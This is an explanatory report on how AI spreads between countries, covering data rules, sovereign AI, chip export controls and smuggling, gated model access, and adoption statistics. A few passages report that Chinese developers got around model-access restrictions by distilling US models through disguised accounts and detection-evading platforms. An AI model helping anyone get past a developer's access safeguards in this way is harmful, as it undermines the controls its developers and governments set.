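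Good developers may both use more AI and make more popular apps, so a correlation between AI use and popularity could mislead. Sun and Trefler therefore used an instrument, a variable that should affect an app's popularity only by changing how much AI it uses. They built it by multiplying three things: how much AI similar apps from other developers used, how much influential AI research the developer's country had produced, and whether the developer had filed an AI patent by 2008, when app stores had barely opened. They reasoned that AI is cheaper where there are many AI scientists, and that this matters most for the kinds of apps that rely on AI.

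Using this instrument, they found that AI raised an app's foreign users by 2.67 log points, which means multiplying the number of users by e^2.67, or about 14. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6-fold to 34-fold. This is the estimated effect of raising an app's AI score by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, not of adding AI to an app that had none.

The direction of the estimated effect is more believable than its size. The same method implies that AI multiplied users in an app's home country by about 138, and few product improvements could do that. Without the instrument, the increase in foreign users is only about fourfold. Developers with AI patents by 2008 were often large technology companies, whose AI-heavy apps may have had other advantages, such as coming preinstalled on phones. Sun and Trefler accounted for advantages shared by all of a company's apps,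 but not for those specific to its AI-heavy apps.

They then compared 60 countries with stricter and looser data rules and concluded that strict rules halve the effect of AI. The halving refers to the number of users. An app that would have had 10,000 users in a foreign country without the extra AI would get 132,000 with it under loose rules and 75,000 under strict ones, a loss of 43 percent. In a separate estimate for the 25 largest economies, the loss is 49 percent. Measured in log points, the effect in the 60-country comparison falls by only 22 percent, from 2.58 to 2.02.

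Localization laws account for only part of this effect. Sun and Trefler used two OECD indexes. One covers rules on transferring and storing data, and the other covers other barriers, such as limits on streaming and advertising or a requirement to open a local office. The strict case combines Indonesia's transfer rules with Egypt's other barriers, so no real country matches it. Indonesia's transfer rules alone would reduce the app's users by 12 percent in the main estimate and 28 percent in the estimate for large economies.

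The table converts their results for actual countries from log points into users. It compares each country's rules in 2020 with having none.

| Country | Users lost, estimate from 60 countries | Users lost, estimate from 25 large economies |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 39% | 41% |
| China | 32% | 38% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 39% |
| India | 27% | 34% |
| Germany | 12% | 20% |
| Japan | 3% | 8% |

Sun and Trefler write that the countries with strong restrictions are usually autocracies, but this pattern is less clear in their own figures. Of the seven large economies with the biggest losses, Egypt and China count as autocracies on the scale they use, while Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and India count as democracies.

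These data end two years before ChatGPT's release. The apps mostly used AI to recommend videos, friends or products, which works poorly without data on each user. In an experiment that Sun and Trefler cite, purchases through recommendations on Alibaba's shopping platform fell by 81 percent when it stopped using personal data. A chatbot can give a new user in Jakarta a good answer without data on earlier Indonesian users, so a ban on sending data abroad might hurt its quality less. But chatbots need far more computing for each request than those apps did, so a requirement to process data locally could raise their costs much more.

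### Trade agreements on data

Many governments have promised one another to let data move across borders. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel found 537 provisions relevant to AI in 137 trade agreements. Few of these provisions are about AI alone. The provisions include bans on data localization and on customs duties for electronic transmissions, as well as protection for source code. About 40 percent are non-binding, so a government can ignore them without facing a formal dispute.

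Sisto and van der Marel used a gravity equation to test whether agreements with more of these provisions raised trade in industries that use a lot of AI. Binding provisions were associated with about 13 percent more trade and non-binding ones with about 12 percent more. Sisto and van der Marel think non-binding provisions help countries agree on technical standards and make their rules compatible.

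The similarity is also a reason for doubt. If an unenforceable promise seems to work as well as a legally binding one, both results may partly reflect governments that were already growing closer. The equation gives each pair of countries its own trend in trade, which reduces this problem but doesn't account for a sudden improvement in relations around the time of signing. Sun and Trefler also cite a study by Herman and Oliver that found only weak evidence that provisions for free data flows increase trade in services.

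### What sovereign AI programs build

Governments apply the term "sovereign AI" to many kinds of projects, from subsidized data centers to models in national languages. Japan has set aside ¥72.5 billion to help domestic companies such as Sakura Internet and KDDI buy AI chips. Nvidia sells complete data center systems, which it calls AI factories, often to national telephone companies. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted sovereign AI since at least 2023, and *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) points out that governments are obvious next customers for Nvidia's chips.

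National models are meant to serve local languages and needs. The Indian company Sarvam trains models mostly on Indian data and runs them on servers in India. OpenAI instead helps governments adapt its existing models. Its OpenAI for Countries program had 18 partnerships in June 2026, some only for schools and universities. Partner countries get a version suited to their language, but don't own the model and can't inspect or change its inner workings.

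American cloud companies also sell "sovereign" regions, which vary in how much control they give customers. In the simplest version, the American company still runs the data center but adds technical protections. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep the encryption keys to their data and cut off Microsoft's access. Amazon has gone further with a European cloud that is physically separate from its others and staffed only by EU residents, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

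Ownership matters because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft and Amazon have implicitly acknowledged that American law still applies to them by promising to fight orders to suspend their services in Europe and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR.

France tries to avoid this problem by requiring cloud companies that handle sensitive government data to be at least 61 percent European-owned and immune from foreign law. Two French-controlled companies, S3NS and Bleu, have sought to meet that standard while using Google's and Microsoft's technology. For defense and intelligence work, governments can buy systems with no connection to the supplier's global network. These offer the most protection against a sudden cutoff but still need replacement parts and software updates.

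### Whether these programs spread AI

Sovereign AI programs spread data centers more than they spread control over them. Richardson and colleagues searched specifically for sovereign computing projects outside the United States, so their data are a useful test of this. American companies operated 56 percent of the projects described as involving AI, weighted by investment, and confirmed domestic operators ran 19 percent. The remaining 25 percent had no identified operator, so the domestic share could be as high as 44 percent. American companies had some role in 93 percent of the AI investment, and every AI project whose chips were identified used American designs. The data end in 2024, before most of the recent projects.

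Software can also tie a country to its supplier. Switching from Nvidia's chips to a competitor's can mean rewriting a lot of code, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains that whoever controls the software that manages the machines (the control plane) can also limit what the local owner can do.

A supplier can also change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved the Stargate UK data center project that the British government had counted on. Export controls can cause delays too, as US controls did for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

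State-backed computing projects do bring some gains. Local construction firms and technicians get work, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that some local developers have gained access to AI chips for the first time. A country with its own chips could also keep running open-weight models if its foreign partners left.

The consultancy Deloitte expects governments and companies to commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI computing in 2026. That is about a tenth of what the world will spend on AI computing clusters this year, and some of the money will take years to spend. Deloitte also expects companies outside the United States and China to increase their share of AI computing from 10 percent to about 20 percent by 2030. Even if that forecast is right, American and Chinese companies would still run about four-fifths of AI computing.

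### Privacy, security and bargaining power

Privacy is the most common reason for keeping data in its home country, but location alone does little to protect it. Rules on who may see the data protect privacy more directly. American law can still reach a hospital's records in Paris if an American company runs the servers, and European law can protect records stored abroad if the company that holds them has to obey it.

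Security is a stronger argument for domestic computing when the danger is a foreign government cutting off access than when it is hackers. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that sovereign clouds give governments more control but no better technical security, and that they cost more. Localization can even reduce security. Payment, cloud and airline companies told the OECD that it left them more exposed to fraud and cyberattacks and less able to recover from shocks. For example, a bank that can't combine records from several countries may not notice that thieves are using a stolen card in all of them. But these companies pay to comply with localization rules, so they have a reason to emphasize the harm.

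Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total cost. The Republic of Agora's report cites a study estimating that proposed EU rules favoring European cloud services would cause annual losses of €29 billion to €610 billion within two years. That range is too wide to be much help in judging whether the rules would be worth the cost.

Localization can also give a government bargaining power, because foreign companies that want its customers have to invest locally. This works best for large markets such as India and the EU. The United States has started to push back. In its 2026 report on foreign trade barriers, it objects to a Canadian proposal to keep government cloud data in Canada, beyond the reach of foreign law. Geist notes that the previous year's report didn't mention sovereign clouds. El Salvador used to require lenders to store credit histories on their own premises, but let them use the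 cloud after trade talks with the United States.

For countries that are behind in AI, adopting it quickly can matter more than controlling it, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Yet poorer countries often have the strictest data rules. The World Bank's *Unlocking digital trade* reports that OECD countries mostly restrict financial or health data, while poorer countries more often restrict all personal data and require local processing. Except for a few very large ones such as India, these poorer countries are also the least likely to have enough paying customers to cover the cost of local chips. A rule limited to health records or government files would protect the most sensitive data and still let a shopkeeper or a student use a model that runs abroad.

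## Export controls and restricted access to models

The US government restricts sales of AI chips to China and several other countries, and some of the strongest models are available only to approved organizations. These limits depend on who the buyer is, so a country can have money, electricity and fast internet and still be unable to get the best AI.

### What a control can act on

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before supplying certain buyers. For AI, controls can apply at five stages, and Chinese companies have reportedly found partial ways around each one.

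| Stage | Main suppliers | Reported ways around a control |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Older machines that need more steps per chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea) | Stockpiles, smuggling, Chinese-made memory |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Smuggling, Chinese-made chips |
| Rented computing | Data centers in Southeast Asia | Middlemen who run chips for Chinese customers |
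| Access to models | Anthropic, OpenAI (United States) | Distillation through disguised accounts |

Chipmaking machines are the hardest to smuggle. An advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by its maker. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, is easier to hide but almost as important. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on components for leading American AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025.

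Renting lets a company use restricted chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home.

### US chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for chips. The rules have become stricter overall, but with several reversals.

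| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits, and equipment controls on 21 more countries under US arms embargoes |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing by country tier and controls on the weights of closed models |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market (lifted in July) |
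| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200, in place of near-automatic refusal |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses |
| November 2026 | License requirement for chips in data centers that supply significant compute to Chinese companies |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have had the most influence on where compute could spread, because it covered the whole world. The Trump administration dropped it after protests from industry and allied governments. That left some doubt about whether exporting advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore still required a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that BIS guidance from May 2026 resolved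 this by confirming a requirement from 2023.

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips among them.

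A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about three months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1, and about four years to perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ in its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a small model without triggering the rule, but not nearly enough in one place to train a frontier model.

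Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so it is too early to measure the rule's full effect.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. A Malaysian cloud company may now have to wait for a license to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. Compute can still spread to these five countries, but American companies will probably own more of it.

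Congress may go further. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them, but that the defense bill had not yet passed.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
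- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and Tokyo Electron and require US permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules.

Tracking would take time to introduce. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to require any security mechanism. That version also accepts "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for if the schedule were predictable.

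### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in court cases and news investigations, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

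The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose Malaysian unit reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers.

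Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia was still investigating and that no company could stop smuggling alone. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he also acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

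An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave a lower central estimate of 452,000, with a range that mostly overlaps Epoch AI's. Both estimates build on earlier work by the think tank CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For a Chinese company that knows the right middleman, the export control on finished chips therefore works much like a tax of 50 to 100 percent. The company can still buy chips, but it can afford fewer of them.

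### What Huawei can make instead

Chinese chips can't yet replace the ones that export controls restrict. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output for the year would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's and less than half of what Google's TPU shipments added in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

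Even that output depends on foreign parts. About 430,000 of the chips use leftover or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips will account for roughly 40 percent of the computing power Huawei produces this year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

By 2028, Nvidia is forecast to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers could provide to Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach only about 11 percent. These forecasts compare peak speeds, and the real gap is probably larger because Huawei's software is weaker.

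*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reaches a similar result even though it assumes very high Chinese production. If Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, it would produce about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Neither forecast covers every Chinese or American chip designer, but the gap is too large for the omissions to reverse.

### Delays at Chinese developers

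Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has reason to worry about such a loss because in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

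Longer intervals between releases would leave users with older models even if each new release were as close to the frontier as before. If a model is five months behind when it comes out and the frontier moves at a steady pace, the developer's best model will be eight months behind on average with a release every six months, and 11 months behind with one release a year. Other Chinese developers could fill some of that gap, unless they lost their overseas compute too.

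Z.ai has already missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a delay that one of The Business Times' sources blamed partly on American companies' growing success at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. If so, limits on compute are also pushing Chinese developers to use it more efficiently, which would offset part of the limits' intended effect.

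### Whether controls preserve a lead or speed up substitutes

Supporters of the controls argue that a shortage of compute keeps Chinese developers behind, and that controls on chipmaking machines prolong the shortage. CFR writes that Huawei can't improve its chips much because its manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

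Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's market share in China fell to zero and that the policy has "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The $12 billion Huawei expects would be up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but Huawei's revenue could pay for research that eventually makes it a serious competitor.

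The controls did not necessarily cause Huawei's growth. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. China evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* likewise describes a Chinese drive to control every layer of the technology, but attributes part of it to recent history. Earlier controls may therefore have strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

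The disagreement is partly about timing. If the most important advances in AI come before 2030, a few years of scarce compute in China could matter more than anything Huawei gains from the shortage. If the competition lasts for decades, a Chinese chip industry that needs no foreign manufacturing equipment would make later controls useless. It could also sell chips to countries that Washington restricts, which would spread compute more widely than the current near-monopoly does.

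For now, the evidence on the size of the compute gap favors supporters of the controls. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory also appear more effective than those on finished chips, which smugglers can move in bulk. It is less certain that this gap keeps China's models behind, because distillation lets Chinese developers make up for some of it.

### Models that only some users can get

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. This restriction stops ordinary users more reliably than it stops a determined company. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model through a platform that switched access methods to avoid detection.

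Governments can restrict models too. The November 2026 rule formally ended the licensing of closed model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, but the US government had already restricted access to models without using those licenses. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security risks, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, many of them among the country's 500 largest companies.

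In November 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, but strong safeguards limit its use in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other form, Mythos 5.2. On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

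The approvals of June 2026 and the public-sector release in November were for American institutions. It is unclear which organizations elsewhere, if any, have Mythos 5.2. British government researchers have tested how well leading American models can carry out cyberattacks, but their access for safety testing doesn't help British hospitals find flaws in their own systems.

In Anderson and van Wincoop's gravity equation, refusing a customer is like an infinite trade cost, so predicted trade is zero however rich or close the two countries are. The control on chips is easier to evade, because a smuggler can deliver a chip for twice the price. Mythos's weights stay on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so a hospital in Nairobi that fails to get approval can't buy the same service from someone else. It can use Fable or an open-weight model, but Fable's safeguards may block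 the security work it needs, and open models are months behind at this kind of task.

Those months matter because attackers will eventually get similar abilities. If open-weight models take six months to match Mythos 5.2 at finding flaws, an approved hospital has six months to repair its systems before any criminal can download an equally capable model. The hospital in Nairobi, without access, gets no such head start. It still benefits when an approved company fixes a widely used browser or operating system, because the update goes out worldwide, but nobody abroad is likely to fix the software that a Kenyan bank or tax office wrote for itself.

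Safety is a serious reason for these limits. A model that can find software flaws for people who want to fix them can also find them for thieves, and the two requests may look identical. Checking who is asking is one of the few ways to tell them apart. Knowledge that helps develop a vaccine can likewise sometimes help make a pathogen more dangerous. The Trump administration was concerned about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026).

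These reasons justify screening users more clearly than they justify favoring Americans. A hospital in Brazil is no more likely than one in Ohio to carry out an attack. But an American company may find the Brazilian hospital harder to vet, and a foreign government could pressure an approved organization into sharing its access. Developers could make vetting easier by working with foreign security agencies that already know their own hospitals and banks, but the risk of government pressure would remain wherever Washington distrusts the foreign government.

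## How quickly AI use spreads between countries

Most AI users rely on chatbots that run in a browser or an app, so they don't need Mythos or their own chips. These chatbots spread between countries much faster than earlier technologies did. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries.

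This comparison makes AI look somewhat more evenly spread than it was. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic gives them a usage index of only about 0.67. ChatGPT also ran on phones, computers and networks that people already had, while electricity companies had to build power stations and string wires to every town. Villages could therefore get ChatGPT almost at once, but only if they already had the internet, which some had waited 20 years for and others still lacked.

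### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compared how the use of 25 technologies grew in different countries over two centuries. A usage curve that started later showed that the technology had arrived late, while one that stayed lower, even after allowing for a late start, showed that people used the technology less intensively.

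Comin and Mestieri found that poor and rich countries became more similar in how long they took to adopt new technologies, but less similar in how intensively they used them. They attribute much of the 20th century's growth in income inequality between countries to these differences in intensity of use.

New technologies can reach poor countries sooner than older ones did, even as the gap in use between rich and poor countries widens. Suppose power looms reach a poor country 60 years after a rich one, but both eventually have ten looms per 1,000 people. Then suppose computers reach the poor country only ten years after the rich one, but the rich country ends up with 800 per 1,000 people and the poor one with 80.

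Chatbots arrive with almost no lag wherever developers offer them and people have internet access. Whether AI repeats the older pattern therefore depends on how many people in each country use it and how much they do with it.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates, for each of 147 economies, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. It divides these economies into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries and a Global South that includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

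The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Most of the second-quarter figures come from RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that reported on Microsoft's September release. The South Korean figure comes from Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026), and the American one from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

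| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio of North to South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
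| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in every period, but the ratio has hardly changed. In early 2026, use rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, with use growing more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to where each group started, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. Over the whole series, it grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South, so in relative terms the South is neither catching up nor falling much further behind.

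If the ratio of AI use in the South to that in the North stays the same, the gap will keep widening for years. At that ratio, when 60 percent of working-age people in the North use AI, 34 percent of those in the South would, a gap of 26 points.

Roughly two-thirds of AI users already live in the South. This estimate follows from the world average, which implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. In the second quarter of 2026, the usage index was about 1.5 for the North and 0.9 for the South.

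The South gained 3.1 percentage points in a little over 13 months. At that pace, it would reach the North's early-2025 level of 22.9 percent in late 2028, about three and a half years later. If use in the South instead kept growing by the same percentage each year, the delay would be about three years. Either delay is short compared with the 20 years the internet took, but several times longer than open-weight models take to match the frontier, so new abilities become available in poor countries long before most people there start using AI.

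### Countries that build AI and countries that use it

The United States builds the best models and has most of the world's AI compute, yet it ranks only 21st for AI use in Microsoft's data. American use rose by 1.7 points in the second quarter, more than the world average, but the country's rank didn't change, which is presumably why MediaPost's article is titled *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

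Jassem (2026) reports in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* that the United Arab Emirates, the leader, has moved further ahead of the world average and widened its lead over Singapore from less than one point to nine. Microsoft credits early government action, including the appointment of a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It also cites a survey in which about 67 percent of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Trust may be a result of AI use as well as a cause. The UAE is also small and rich, so a larger or poorer country might not get the same results from the same policies.

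### How reliable the estimates are

Microsoft mainly sees what people do on Windows computers and tablets, and it scales the numbers up using each country's mix of devices and the share of its internet use that happens on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that some countries without enough data are assigned their region's average. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

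Microsoft's figures also depend on which tools it tracks. It tracks 19, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Someone who uses only Doubao isn't counted as an AI user, and China is large enough that missing such people could noticeably lower the average for the South. Microsoft also has limited coverage of parts of China, Russia and Iran.

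Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the measure for Microsoft, acknowledge in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that relying on Microsoft's own data may bias it. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* provides an independent check for some countries. It uses web traffic estimates to count unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then divides by population. In countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, average use rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later.

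Microsoft's estimates of AI use and the OECD researchers' web-traffic estimates agree better on the current level than on growth. Both are about 63 percent for Singapore in early 2026. But the web-traffic estimate was 36 percent in January 2025, while Microsoft's was already 58.6 percent for the first half of that year. The periods don't match exactly, and the OECD researchers divide by the whole population instead of the working-age population, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Microsoft's growth rates, and any forecast based on them, are therefore uncertain.

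### Income and the use of Claude

Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent more GDP per person tend to use Claude 0.7 percent more per working-age person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A country with a GDP of $80,000 per person would use it about 11 times as much as one with $2,500.

This relationship is steeper than Microsoft's figures suggest. Even if incomes in the North were only three times those in the South, which is less than the true difference, Anthropic's elasticity would imply a ratio of 2.2 instead of 1.8. This is probably because the two companies measure different things. Microsoft counts a person once, whether they visit a chatbot daily or once in the period, while Anthropic measures how much people use one product, which they use mostly for programming and other professional work.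 The rankings also differ. Israel had the highest usage index for Claude but the 13th-highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's data for early 2026.

Income isn't necessarily the cause of heavy AI use. Anthropic points out that countries with heavy use also tend to have good internet connections and many office jobs. Use can also change much faster than income does. South Korea's rate of AI use rose by more than half in about a year.

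Claude use rises more steeply with income among US states than among countries. Among states, each 1 percent more GDP per person goes with 1.8 percent more use. A state 20 percent richer than another would use Claude about 39 percent more, compared with 14 percent more for a country. But income explains less of the variation among states, because many are far from the trend. Anthropic's best guess is that local industries also affect use. Washington, D.C., where many people edit documents for a living, had the highest index, at 3.82.

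In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that states with little use were catching up fast enough to equalize use per person in two to five years. It found no similar catch-up among countries. The result for states needs some caution because it rests on two samples taken a few months apart, and chance alone can make states appear to converge. Suppose two states use Claude equally, but by chance the first sample gives one an index of 0.8 and the other 1.2. The next sample will probably put both nearer to 1, as if the lower one had caught up. Small states with few conversations in the sample are most prone to this error.

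The same kind of error would also make countries appear to converge. Anthropic found no convergence, so its result is fairly good evidence that poor countries weren't catching up in their use of Claude, at least over those few months.

### Electricity, connections and skills

Microsoft blames limited electricity, internet access and digital skills for the South's lower use. Its figures make it possible to compare these barriers.

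| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.1 |
| People who use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.4 |
| People with basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.5 |
| Working-age people who use AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.8 |
| AI users per 100 internet users | 31 | 23 | 1.3 |
| AI users per 100 people with digital skills | 39 | 32 | 1.2 |

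The last two rows are rough estimates because they divide a share of working-age people by a share of the whole population. Still, internet access seems to account for about half of the difference between North and South. Misra and colleagues also found considerable AI use among people in poorer countries who are online, which they interpret as a sign of unmet demand.

AI use may not rise automatically as more people get connected, for two reasons. Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so part of the link between the two comes from the method. People already online in poor countries also tend to be richer, younger and better educated than their neighbors who are offline. A newly connected farmer who can't read would be less likely to use a chatbot than a student who has been online for years.

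Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed for AI. Most of them probably have electricity but lack digital skills. By the averages in the table, less than a third of the world's people are offline, but nearly half lack basic digital skills.

Conditions in some regions are also much worse than the averages. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 900 million people, more than half of the population, are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Even households with electricity may lose it for several hours a day. In South Asia, the World Bank lists unreliable power, slow broadband and low adult literacy among the obstacles.

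### Price

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.3 percent of an $80,000 income and almost 10 percent of a $2,500 income. Many people in poor countries also don't have a credit card.

DeepSeek removed both obstacles with a free chatbot and an open-weight model. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. ChatGPT also has a free version, so price is only part of the explanation. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa and bundled it with telephone services. DeepSeek's market share was highest in China (89 percent), Belarus (56 percent), Cuba (49 percent) and Russia (43 percent), where American services face restrictions.

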